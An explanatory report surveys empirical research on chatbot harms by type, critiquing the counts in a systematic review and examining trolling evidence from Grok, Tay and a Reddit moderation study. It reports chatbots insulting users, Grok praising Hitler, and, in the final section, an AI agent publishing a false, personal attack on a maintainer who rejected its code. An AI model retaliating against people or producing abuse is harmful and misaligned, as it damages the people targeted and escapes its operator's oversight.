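# Empirical evidence on chatbot-related online harms, by type of harm

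## What counts as a chatbot-related online harm, and what counts as evidence for one?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one of the earliest, ELIZA, in 1966. It picked out key words in a user's message and returned a prepared phrase, so the word "mother" produced a request to hear more about the family. Most chatbots of the next five decades used similar scripts and matching rules, and their output seldom strayed far from what a programmer had written. A few learned from their users instead, with mixed results. In 2016 Microsoft put a bot called Tay on Twitter and soon took it down, after users got it to post racist and sexist remarks, partly through a "repeat after me" function.

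Current chatbots usually run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced this kind of chatbot to the general public. An LLM composes a new reply to each prompt, so nobody has read the reply before the user does. Some of these chatbots are general assistants, while others are companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or character.

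Most of these conversations are private, but chatbots now also post publicly. On X, formerly Twitter, users can mention the chatbot Grok in a thread and it replies there. X integrated Grok on 7 March 2025, and *Asking Grok* (2026) samples Grok's replies from that date. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 such threads and found that users often called on Grok to settle political arguments. Unlike private chats, public threads have onlookers whom users may want to impress, which matters a good deal for harms such as trolling.

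*The Role of AI Chatbots in Facilitating Online Harm*, a systematic review (a literature survey that follows a stated search procedure) by Amidu, uses "online harm" to mean any online activity with the potential to harm individuals or society. That definition is broad enough to include both a stolen pension and a rude reply that nobody read, so it helps to distinguish the chatbot's role in the harm, the type of harm, and the evidence for it.

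### Four roles

A chatbot can do the harm itself. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines screenshots that Replika users posted on Reddit. In one, the chatbot replied "You're a failure" when a user asked what it had learned about them.

A chatbot can also be the target of hostility. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked at hostile messages that people send to chatbots, such as a complaint that the assistant is useless and keeps making the same mistake. Whether insulting a chatbot harms anyone is a separate question.

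In a third role, the chatbot is a tool that one person uses against another, and the victim may never have used one. *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes a man who allegedly programmed chatbots to converse with strangers on social media. This was part of a campaign against women he knew that also involved fake nude images and hacked accounts. A federal court later sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

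Finally, the chatbot can be the source of information a person relies on. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, while the normal maximum is 7.3.

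A chatbot can have two roles in the same event. If a swindler sets up a chatbot that recommends a fake investment, it is the swindler's tool and the victim's source. Zhang and colleagues use four different roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler), which depend on whether the user or the chatbot started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. Their scheme makes finer distinctions between kinds of chatbot conduct, but it doesn't cover harmful behaviour directed at a chatbot.

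### Types of harm

| Harm | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trolling | Provoking or disrupting others online for amusement or effect, usually before an audience | A user prompts a bot to mock the other people in a public thread |
| Abuse | Insulting, threatening or degrading language aimed at someone | A companion chatbot calls its user worthless |
| Harassment | Unwanted conduct towards a particular person that persists or recurs | Sexual advances continue after the user refuses |
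| Fraud | Deceiving someone to get money, goods or access to accounts | A bot poses as a bank's help desk |
| Privacy loss | Exposure or collection of personal information against someone's wishes | A user extracts a stranger's address |
| Misinformation | False information in general | A chatbot gives the wrong date for an election |
| Disinformation | False information that someone spreads on purpose | A campaign has a chatbot write fake news |
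| Manipulation | Influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as against persuasion by reasons and evidence | A chatbot makes a user feel guilty for logging off |
| Damage to mental health | New or worse distress, dependence, delusion or self-harm | A user's delusion deepens over weeks of agreeable replies |

Other lists include some different harms. Netsafe, an online-safety organisation in New Zealand, lists extremism and child sexual exploitation. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, includes effects on critical thinking.

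The types overlap, and some of the overlaps affect the counts. Disinformation differs from misinformation only in intent, and the relevant intent here is a person's. A false paragraph that would be misinformation if a chatbot wrote it by mistake is disinformation if a propagandist requested it. False claims can also be manipulative. Zhang and colleagues found Replika producing lines such as "I don't feel like an AI anymore," which they classed as false information, although they thought the lines seemed designed to build intimacy with the user. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deliberate deception as a special case of manipulation, so a coder using their definitions might well have classed some of these lines as manipulation. Abuse also gradually becomes harassment as a single insult turns into daily insults.

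Some types of harm are easier to identify than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared the results of five popular safety tests on 13 open-source models. The tests ranked the models similarly on concrete categories such as fraud, but not on hate and privacy, where context determines whether a reply is harmful.

### Kinds of evidence

Research in this field uses six kinds of evidence, ranging roughly from the furthest from real harm to the closest. Evidence closer to harm isn't necessarily stronger, since a case report directly describes an injury but covers only one person.

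In an **output test**, researchers send chosen prompts to a chatbot and grade the replies. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), for example, used synthetic abusive prompts and no real users. Such tests are repeatable, allow comparison between models, and can catch a failure before release. They establish that a chatbot can produce a certain reply, but scores also depend partly on how the test is designed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* recombined the prompts and grading methods of five tests and found that changing the grader affected the results more than changing the prompts. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that detecting manipulative language in a reply does not show whether it influenced anyone, and that tests of single replies miss harms that build up over weeks,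 where each message looks fine by itself.

An **experiment with participants** can show cause and effect because the researchers control who talks to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief on a topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted for at least five exchanges with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated their belief again and chose whether to commit money in line with it. Experiments are limited because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants. They measure small, reversible changes instead and have to argue that these stand in for large ones.

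A **usage-log study** examines real users' conversations with a deployed chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues rate logs highest for realism, and large sets of logs can contain events too rare to appear in a laboratory study. However, companies hold most of the logs, and logs don't show what happens after a user closes the window. The users may also be unrepresentative. Zeng and colleagues analysed 777,453 conversations, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing and probing models, and they warn against treating their rates as typical of general chatbot use.

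**Surveys and user complaints** can show what the logs leave out, such as how a person felt and for how long. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) gathered 290 usable accounts of bad experiences with chatbots, and in about half of them the person reported interference with daily activities. But the survey included only people who had already had a negative psychological experience with a chatbot, so it cannot show how common such experiences are. Zhang and colleagues' screenshots show real exchanges, but users also chose which ones to post, and people tend to post what is funny or shocking.

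A **case report** describes one person in detail. It can establish that something happened at least once and trace a plausible path to it, though evidence for part of that path is often missing. In the bromide case, the doctors never saw the patient's chat log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, which makes the patient's story credible but doesn't confirm it. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who report a case of psychosis in a chatbot user, note that it is unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse.

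**Population data** (hospital admissions, deaths, police reports or fraud losses for a whole country or region) could show whether a harm is common or growing. Linking a change to chatbots also requires records of who used them and a way to rule out other changes in the same years. Psychiatric Times (2025) called its own evidence on psychiatric harms anecdotal because, as of August 2025, nobody was monitoring chatbot harms systematically.

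### Process, outcome and relevance

Researchers can measure harmful conduct or harmful results, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm and outcome harm. They argue that a manipulative message always does process harm, because it tries to get around a person's reasoning. It does outcome harm only if it works and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. They measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome harm by tracking changes in participants' beliefs and choices. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes, so counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring effects on people.

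The distinction between process and outcome also applies to the other types of harm. A chatbot's insult is process, and the distress it causes is outcome. Some laws depend mainly on outcomes. For example, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Zhang and colleagues count a harm as "actual" when the user reports being harmed or reacts with sadness, anger or fear. This is weak evidence of an outcome, since an angry Reddit post may reflect either brief or lasting distress.

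Evidence for a harm can be direct or tangential. A direct study examines a chatbot and measures the harm in question. A tangential study is listed under that harm in a review but examines something else, such as a detection tool or ordinary social media posts. Amidu's review of 71 studies, for example, includes one on coronavirus memes in India and another on a chatbot that intercepts drone communications. Both may be good research, but neither provides much evidence about how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. A study can also be direct evidence for one harm and tangential for another. Zeng and colleagues' study is direct evidence about people abusing chatbots but only tangential evidence about the reverse.

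### From a test score to a number of people

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to 10% of the prompts in a test about medicines. The test alone does not show how many people the chatbot harms. The table shows two sets of invented figures for one week, assuming that each person asks one question.

| Fact needed | Low guess | High guess | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask about medicines | 100,000 | 100,000 | Usage logs |
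| Share of real answers that are bad | 2% | 10% | Usage logs, with experts checking the answers |
| Share of people who act on a bad answer | 10% | 50% | Experiments and surveys |
| Share of those who come to harm | 5% | 20% | Medical follow-up |
| **People harmed** | **10** | **1,000** | |

The two columns differ by a factor of a hundred, yet both are consistent with the same test result. Test writers often choose hard prompts, so the share of bad answers can fall to 2% in ordinary use. It could also rise if real users leave out details that the test prompts included.

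The last percentage doesn't show how much the likely harm varies between people. The scoring guide in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the same advice differently for different users, on a scale of likely harm from 1 to 7. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt scores a 7, but the same advice might not harm someone with a good salary.

People also ask more than one question. If 10% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The errors probably aren't independent, since a chatbot that gives wrong information about a drug once is likely to do so again.

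How much harm the chatbot caused also depends on what people would have done without it. If six of the ten people in the low column would have found the same bad advice on a website, the chatbot accounts for four extra injuries. If its good answers also kept twenty other people from making a dangerous mistake, it prevented more injuries that week than it caused.

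## How much research addresses each kind of harm directly?

Nobody has counted all the research on chatbot harms. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of harms from large language models, draws on nine databases and search services because no single one covers the whole subject. Other reviews each cover part of the field. The scope of Amidu's systematic review, a preprint, comes closest to the list of harms in the previous section and includes trolling, cyberbullying, disinformation, manipulation and deceptive dialogue.

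Amidu's list of studies is useful, but its totals don't reliably show how much research exists on each harm. By the count below, only 27 of the 72 studies examine a chatbot and measure one of the harms, and only seven of those 27 measure effects on people.

### Amidu's review

Amidu searched Scopus, Web of Science, ProQuest, Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and Semantic Scholar for studies in English from 2020 to 2025. To qualify, a study had to report empirical data on harmful behaviour by chatbots or by the people using them. The search returned 4,722 records, of which 2,446 were duplicates. Amidu screened the remaining 2,276 titles and abstracts with help from ChatGPT, checked its output by hand, and rejected 2,218. Of the 58 studies left, one was unavailable and the other 57 passed the full reading. Amidu found another 14 by following citations backwards and forwards, for a total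 of 71.

Amidu sorts the harms in these studies into four groups:

- 28 studies developed detailed lists of harms, including abuse in conversation, cyberattacks and privacy violations.
- 13 examined disinformation.
- 14 examined effects on users, such as false memories and shifts in moral judgment.
- 8 raised wider ethical and social concerns, such as a loss of trust in society.

Most of the studies were experiments, though Amidu doesn't give a figure. "Experiment" here includes changing a system's settings as well as changing what participants see, so an attack on software counts as one, just as a trial with human subjects does. Eighteen studies describe ways to get past chatbots' safety filters.

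Only nine of the 71 studies used an explicit theory, and together they drew on ten theories, mostly from psychology. Brendel and colleagues, for example, used frustration–aggression theory to study why people become hostile to chatbots. Amidu takes the shortage of theory as a sign that the field still mostly describes harms and seldom explains how they come about.

### Problems with the counts

The four groups add up to 63, so at least eight studies are missing from them, and more could be missing if some studies belong to two groups. The largest group differs from the others because it contains the 28 studies that produced a list of harms, rather than studies of a particular harm such as disinformation. We therefore can't tell from this grouping which harms those 28 studies examined.

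The list of included studies doesn't match the total either. It has 72 titles, and its yearly figures match Amidu's only in 2022.

| Year | Amidu's count | Titles in Amidu's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7 | 8 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 23 | 21 |
| 2024 | 20 | 22 |
| 2025 (part of the year) | 15 | 16 |
| **Total** | **71** | **72** |

These differences are small. On either count, 13 studies date from before 2023 and the rest followed the release of ChatGPT.

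It is more worrying that Amidu kept all 57 studies after reading them in full. Reviewers read full texts partly to catch papers that looked relevant from the abstract but aren't, and they usually exclude some. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a review of manipulative design, kept 28 of 36 papers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of language models and harmful content, kept 372 of 751.

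Some of the listed studies probably should have failed. Judging by their titles, at least five are not about chatbots:

- Parray's chapter on a meme about India's coronavirus curfew
- Durántez-Stolle and colleagues' study of a Twitter hashtag about a Spanish politician
- Boucher and colleagues' study of attacks on search engines
- Han and colleagues' study of "hate raids" on the streaming site Twitch
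- Ba and colleagues' study of programs that turn text into images

Some of these may be among the 14 later additions, but Amidu reports applying the same criteria to those. Amidu then uses the search engine study three times in the findings, as evidence about Google's AI models, as evidence about Microsoft's, and as an example of a way to get past chatbots' safety filters. Amidu's quality criteria also include peer review, but the reference list cites 14 of the 72 studies as preprints.

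Amidu also credits at least six findings to the wrong papers, as a comparison with the listed titles makes clear.

| Finding | Paper that Amidu credits | Listed paper that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Study of fox8, a network of AI-run Twitter accounts | Schiller Hansen and Søgaard, on "captivation lures" and social robots | Yang and Menczer, on an AI-powered malicious botnet |
| 96% success rate in attacks on the model MiniGPT-4 | Zhou and colleagues, on AI-generated misinformation | R. Wang and colleagues, on attacks against models that read images |
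| Shoppers' intention to buy rises when a chatbot's style suits their outlook ("regulatory fit") | Veisi and colleagues, on chatbot scams | S. Choi, on chatbot style and purchase intention |
| ChatGPT puts deceptive designs into websites | W. Lin and colleagues, on an attack that biases a model's answers | Krauß and colleagues, on deceptive designs in generated websites |
| A tool tells bots' tweets from people's with 79% accuracy | Doshi and colleagues, on "sleeper" disinformation bots | Hajli and colleagues, on social bots and disinformation |
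| AI-written misinformation differs in language from human misinformation | Zellagui and colleagues, on cryptocurrency fraud | Zhou and colleagues, on AI-generated misinformation |

The citation for the 96% figure therefore leads to a paper on a different subject. The original studies may be sound, but it is safer to take findings directly from them than from the review. The errors also make the four group totals hard to trust, since Amidu doesn't publish a full list of which study went into which group.

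### Recounting the studies by harm

The table below is this report's own count of the 72 titles. It classifies each study by its title, with the help of Amidu's description where the title is vague and the description seems to be of the right paper. It asks three questions about each study:

1. Does it examine a chatbot, in any of the four roles (doing the harm, receiving hostility, serving as someone's tool or acting as a source of information)?
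2. Does it measure the harm in question, either as conduct or as an outcome?
3. Does it measure effects on people, such as changes in their beliefs, feelings or behaviour?

A study is direct if the answers to the first two questions are both yes, and tangential otherwise. Doubtful answers count as no. Each study appears once, under its main harm.

For the study of Replika by Zhang and colleagues, the answer to all three questions is yes. Its six categories of harmful chatbot behaviour include harassment and verbal abuse, and the researchers noted how users reacted. *ToxicChat*, by Z. Lin and colleagues, uses real conversations between people and an AI system but tests how well software detects toxic messages, so the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. For Parray's chapter on the curfew meme, the answer to the first question is no.

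| Harm | Direct studies | Direct studies that measure effects on people | Tangential studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Abuse or harassment by a chatbot | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Abuse of a chatbot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Manipulation and other influence | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Damage to mental health | 1 | 1 | 1 |
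| **Total** | **27** | **7** | **24** |

The other 21 studies cover other topics. Ten concern cyberattacks and software security, four concern ways to get past safety filters, and three look at bias, for example in medical advice. Two describe chatbots built to help catch criminals. The last two are a general safety test and a study of how people judge all AI systems after one misbehaves.

Eight studies address false information directly, more than any other harm, but they cover different questions. Three evaluate what chatbots produce about war, health or politics. Two test whether talking to a chatbot gives people false memories. Two examine bots that post on social media, and one tests whether a chatbot repeats false statements planted in its memory. So even the most studied harm has at most three direct studies on any one question.

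Amidu found no direct studies of trolling, which is striking because more than a dozen of the search terms concern trolling, humour or mischief, including "satirical trolling", "playful disruption" and "irony". The closest of the five matches is Vorsino's article, which interprets the gender and race of Microsoft's bot Tay. The other four are the studies of the meme, the hashtag and the hate raids, and a chapter on detecting deceptive content.

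Of the four direct studies of fraud, three show what ChatGPT can contribute to a scam, such as a phishing message, and one collects users' narratives about scam chatbots. Judging by their titles, none measures what victims lost. The list also has no study of one person using a chatbot to harass another, as the man in the Massachusetts cyberstalking case allegedly did.

Mental health has only one direct study, by R. Choi and colleagues, on how chatbots both help and hinder recovery from eating disorders. This count probably reflects Amidu's search more than the state of research. The search terms don't include "mental health", "suicide", "delusion" or "dependence", but they do include "attack", which may explain why there are so many cybersecurity papers. "Fraud", "scam" and "privacy" are also missing, so the counts for those harms are probably too low as well. Diel and colleagues review mental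 health harms specifically in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

Search terms can greatly change how many papers a search finds. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes pilot searches for work on the ethics of human-like chatbots. Requiring each record to contain a term such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT" cut the number of hits from 378 to 60 in Scopus and from 288 to 47 in Web of Science. Many papers on ethics don't name a model in the title, abstract or keywords.

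The counts also depend on the coding rule. Seven of the tangential studies test text from a language model outside any conversation. Bai and colleagues, for example, tested whether messages written by a model could change people's minds about policy. Arguably, the same text would work much the same way in a chat window. Counting these seven as direct would raise the total number of direct studies from 27 to 34, and the number that measure effects on people from seven to about 12. False information would go from eight direct studies to 11, manipulation from four to seven, and abuse by chatbots from five to six. Trolling would stay at zero and mental health at one.

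A stricter reader could also stop counting some studies as direct. Krügel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's moral advice sways people's judgment. Their study is the only direct one in the manipulation row that measures effects on people, but advice can sway someone without deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Without this study, the list has no direct evidence that a chatbot's manipulation affected anyone. In three of the other direct studies, on false replies, toxic replies and biased answers, an attacker first tampers with the chatbot or the prompt. These studies show that the harm is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

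### Which chatbots researchers study

Amidu found that ChatGPT and other OpenAI models dominate the research, again without giving a number. The titles support this. Ten of the 72 titles name ChatGPT, two name Bing's chatbot and one names Replika. None names Claude, Grok or Character.AI, although some studies test several models without listing them in the title.

The larger survey by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues shows the same pattern. They searched for work on language models and harmful content from January 2022 to May 2025, and found that GPT models had the largest share of studies. Gemini and the Chinese models Qwen and Baichuan had little coverage. Researchers have practical reasons to study OpenAI's models, which are popular and easy to access.

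The concentration matters most for companion chatbots. Amidu counts only four studies of Replika and describes the harms in them as the most severe in intimate relationships. Three of the four are easy to identify in the list. Two of these use reviews from the Google Play Store and the third uses screenshots that users chose to post, so all three depend on people who felt strongly enough to post. Tests on ChatGPT can't replace research on companion chatbots, because talking to a companion every night for a year is a very different experience from asking ChatGPT for a recipe.

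Many studies also cover just one system. Keijsers and colleagues tested only Cleverbot, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues only GPT-4o. Two of the studies on toxic replies used BlenderBot, an older research chatbot, and a few similar models. Testing so few systems makes it hard to tell whether a fault belongs to one product or to chatbots in general. The better-designed comparisons ask several chatbots the same questions. Makhortykh and colleagues, for example, tested three chatbots this way on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine.

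### Other maps of the literature

Narrower reviews fill some of the gaps. In *Exploring the Dark Corners of Human-Chatbot Interactions*, De Cicco (2024) reviewed work on hostility towards chatbots, searching two databases for publications from January 1989 to July 2023. The search found relatively few studies for such a long period, and the review includes theoretical and conceptual work as well as empirical research. Because the search ended eight months after the release of ChatGPT, most of the work it could find concerns older chatbots with scripted replies. The review therefore provides little evidence on whether people treat a fluent chatbot better or worse than a clumsy one.

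On manipulation, Zinke-Wehlmann reviewed 28 studies of conversational AI and "dark patterns", designs that steer people into doing things they didn't intend, such as buying something by accident. Zinke-Wehlmann classed ten as research that uses AI to detect or redesign dark patterns, and 11 as research on the new problems conversational AI brings. A heading like "AI and manipulation" would cover all 21, although nearly half treat AI as part of the solution. Only one reviewer sorted the studies, so it is unknown how often another would have agreed.

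In a related review, Ferrario and colleagues covered 22 studies on the ethics of making chatbots seem human. Deception and overreliance recur as concerns, but the team found little empirical work connecting what happens in conversations to design advice. Much of this literature consists of arguments about what human-like chatbots might do to people. These arguments may be right, but they shouldn't be counted as measured harms.

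Zhang, Zhu and colleagues provide the largest overview of research on insults and hate, covering 372 studies. Most deal with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easy to label and turn into a standard test, or with bias against particular groups. Harassment gets less attention despite being common online. This fits how researchers usually measure harmful text. A toxicity classifier, software that scores text for insults and threats, can assess one message at a time, but harassment usually depends on what came before, such as whether the other person had already asked for it to stop.

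In one breakdown from their survey, 287 entries treated language models as a way to improve safety, for example by detecting hate speech, and 163 treated them as a source of harm. A study could be counted more than once, so these figures are not shares of the 372 studies.

Research on other subjects also focuses more on how chatbots could help than on the harm they cause. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) covers 40 articles on chatbots and partner or sexual violence, and 26 of them describe building chatbots to support survivors. Lafrance St-Martin and Villeneuve (2024) review research on chatbots and bullying, emphasizing how chatbots could help deal with it. A search for "chatbot" and "bullying" would return a fair number of papers but little evidence about chatbots that bully.

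Studies of chatbots as mental health treatment have mostly not been a good source of evidence on harm, even though they follow people who are already vulnerable. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviews 20 studies, only three of which mention potential harms, and those only briefly. None systematically checked whether its chatbot was safe for users at high risk.

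A paper can also mention a harm without studying it. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) counts the harms mentioned in papers on language models at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. Three papers mention hate speech, or 1.96%, which implies a total of about 153 papers. In one of the three, the researchers built a journaling tool, warned participants that the model might produce offensive text, and offered them mental health support in case it did. These precautions don't show how often the model produced offensive text or whether anyone was upset by it.

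Company reports don't fill the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 evaluations from after release, mostly by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. The study's seven categories include privacy and hate speech, but none is for fraud, manipulation or mental health. The researchers left out effects on people and society because those depend on how someone uses a model after release. So even this large collection is mainly about the models and what they cost to build and run.

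Markham and colleagues give the longest list of harms. They name 13 groups of harm to individual users and consider many of them underreported. They draw on news stories as well as academic work, so they can include harms that researchers haven't studied yet, but a harm can also be on the list because of a few widely reported cases.

Another gap is long-term evidence. Amidu notes that most of the studies in the review last a few weeks at most and take place in artificial settings. RC Trust's *only time will tell* (2026) describes Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter's survey of long-term studies of AI companions, and notes that most existing research on companions captures only a single moment. Dependence and withdrawal from other people, if chatbots cause them, would take longer to develop. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) describes both as documented in some groups of users,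 but finds no estimate of how much of either chatbots cause across the population. Randomised trials are more common for therapy chatbots, while the evidence on companions is more often observational or based on interviews.

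## What is known about trolling by chatbots and with chatbots?

None of the 72 studies on Amidu's list directly examines trolling, and newer research only partly fills that gap. One newer study covers Grok's public replies on X, and another covers chatbot conversations with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments, but neither is mainly about trolling. No study covered here measures how trolling by or through a chatbot affects the people it targets.

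Trolling can involve a chatbot in three ways. The chatbot can provoke people, a person can use it to provoke others, or people can troll the chatbot itself in front of an audience.

Users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist remarks were both trolling it and using it to offend other people who read its posts. Tay also produced some offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post on 25 March 2016, two days after the launch, and attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Most accounts of Tay rely on screenshots of its worst posts, so they don't show what share of its output was offensive.

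### How often Grok's replies are toxic

The GrokSet collection by Migliarini and colleagues contains 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads in which Grok replied, dating from March to early October 2025. The researchers searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks, usually taking up to 300 conversations per block, and traced each thread back to the posts that led to the reply. They then ran the replies through Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and three people read everything it flagged.

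Detoxify flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, which implies a total of about 400,000.

| Category | Flagged replies |
|---|---|
| Obscene | 150 |
| General toxicity | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Severe toxicity, threats or attacks on someone's identity | 0 |

Many of these replies probably weren't trolling. In one thread, a user asked Grok to translate a condolence message about deadly rains in Nepal, with added curse words and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. The result was crude, and arguably a joke at the expense of whoever wrote the condolences, but it insulted nobody. The 63 insults, about one in every 6,500 replies, are closer to trolling. One called a user "dipshit" before explaining why a page had disappeared from a US Defense Department website.

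Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. The researchers read the flagged replies and found two main patterns. In one, the user had told Grok to play a character, and so was deliberately using it as a tool, perhaps against someone else in the thread. In the other, the user had been rude or profane and Grok copied the tone, which is closer to a chatbot being provocative by itself. The researchers don't report how many replies fit each pattern, or how many were aimed at another person.

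A low toxicity rate also doesn't rule out trolling, because Detoxify scores the wording of a reply and a troll can bait people with polite wording. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that standard classifiers struggle with sarcasm and provocation.

Trolls care about getting a reaction, and Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread. But nearly all of Grok's posts were civil, so this average doesn't show how people responded to the 366 that weren't.

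### Deleted posts and the events of July 2025

The researchers describe 0.09% as a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. They found threads by searching for Grok's replies, so they couldn't find a thread through a reply that had already been deleted. If X had deleted one toxic reply for every one it left up, the true rate would be about twice as high. Moderators are also more likely to delete a threat than a swear word, so the zeros are the least reliable figures in the table.

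On 8 July 2025, in the middle of the study period, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, began deleting the posts. On 12 July it apologised on X, blaming a code update, active for 16 hours, which it said made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Under the faulty instructions, Grok was to match the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid to offend "politically correct" people. Migliarini and colleagues found the same copying of tone on ordinary days, but in July the developer's instructions encouraged it.

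GrokSet nevertheless contains no flagged attacks on anyone's identity. Deletion or sampling could explain this. The researchers had halved their sampling rate that month to about 150 conversations per six-hour block, so 16 hours would have produced only about 400 threads, or 0.2% of the collection. The classifier may also have missed some posts, because it checked for identity attacks only in replies that scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, and antisemitic insinuations without rude words may score lower. Migliarini and colleagues don't discuss the July posts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

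The 0.09% figure is a seven-month average, and it probably far understates how often people reading Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July saw hateful ones.

### People who troll chatbots

Migliarini and colleagues also looked at users who try to provoke Grok. They had Google's Gemini model label threads as trolling or not, but published no counts. From reading examples, they found that Grok seldom confronted the user or refused to answer, and usually deflected with a mild joke and a change of subject. In their example, which is gentle teasing at most, one user scoffs that AI could never go on a three-day bender, and another asks Grok whether AI can drink. Grok says no and offers to analyse cocktail recipes.

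Counts from this method would have been hard to interpret anyway. The instructions to Gemini define trolling as disruption for the troll's own amusement and distinguish it from heated argument. But the labelling rule counts any conversation that contains sarcasm or clear misinformation as trolling, which would include one where someone repeats a false rumour they sincerely believe.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers, although for private chats. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. Whenever moderators removed a comment that a classifier also rated as toxic, a bot invited the commenter to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour online. Of 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to a conversation and the rest to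 a control group.

About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, such as swearing at the chatbot, dismissing it or trying to get around its safety rules. In the first months, many users found the chatbot condescending, so the researchers redesigned it, and hostility fell sharply.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the invitation | The removed comment | How the user interacts on Reddit |
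| Chatbot's opening question | Why did you write that comment? | What makes a conversation productive, or have you ever behaved badly online? |
| Invited users who agreed | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The new design may well have helped, but it can't be credited with the whole drop, because the invitation changed at the same time and the share of invited users who accepted it fell by more than half. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more toxic comment history were more likely to be hostile in the chat. If the milder invitation attracted people with less toxic histories, hostility would have fallen even with the old chatbot.

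The chatbots never replied in anger, and users who tried to troll them often got bored and left. This fits the idea that trolls want a reaction. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, people who had chatted with them were not detectably less toxic on Reddit than the control group, and moderators removed their comments about as often.

The 21% figure comes from a group selected for recent toxic behaviour, so it would be a poor estimate for chatbot users in general. These chats also had no audience, which makes much of the hostility closer to private abuse of a chatbot than to trolling. The people the participants had insulted on Reddit took no part in the study.

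### AI agents that attack people by name

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as editing files or publishing web pages, often with little supervision. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the Python programming language. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

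The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then looked into his past contributions and published a blog post with his name in the title, accusing him of prejudice and attributing his decision to insecurity. Some of the details were false. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later apologized, but the first post stayed online.

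The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator said they supervised the agent mostly through very short messages such as "respond how you want". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that stores an agent's personality in a text file. This agent's file included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down", but also the line "Don't be an asshole".

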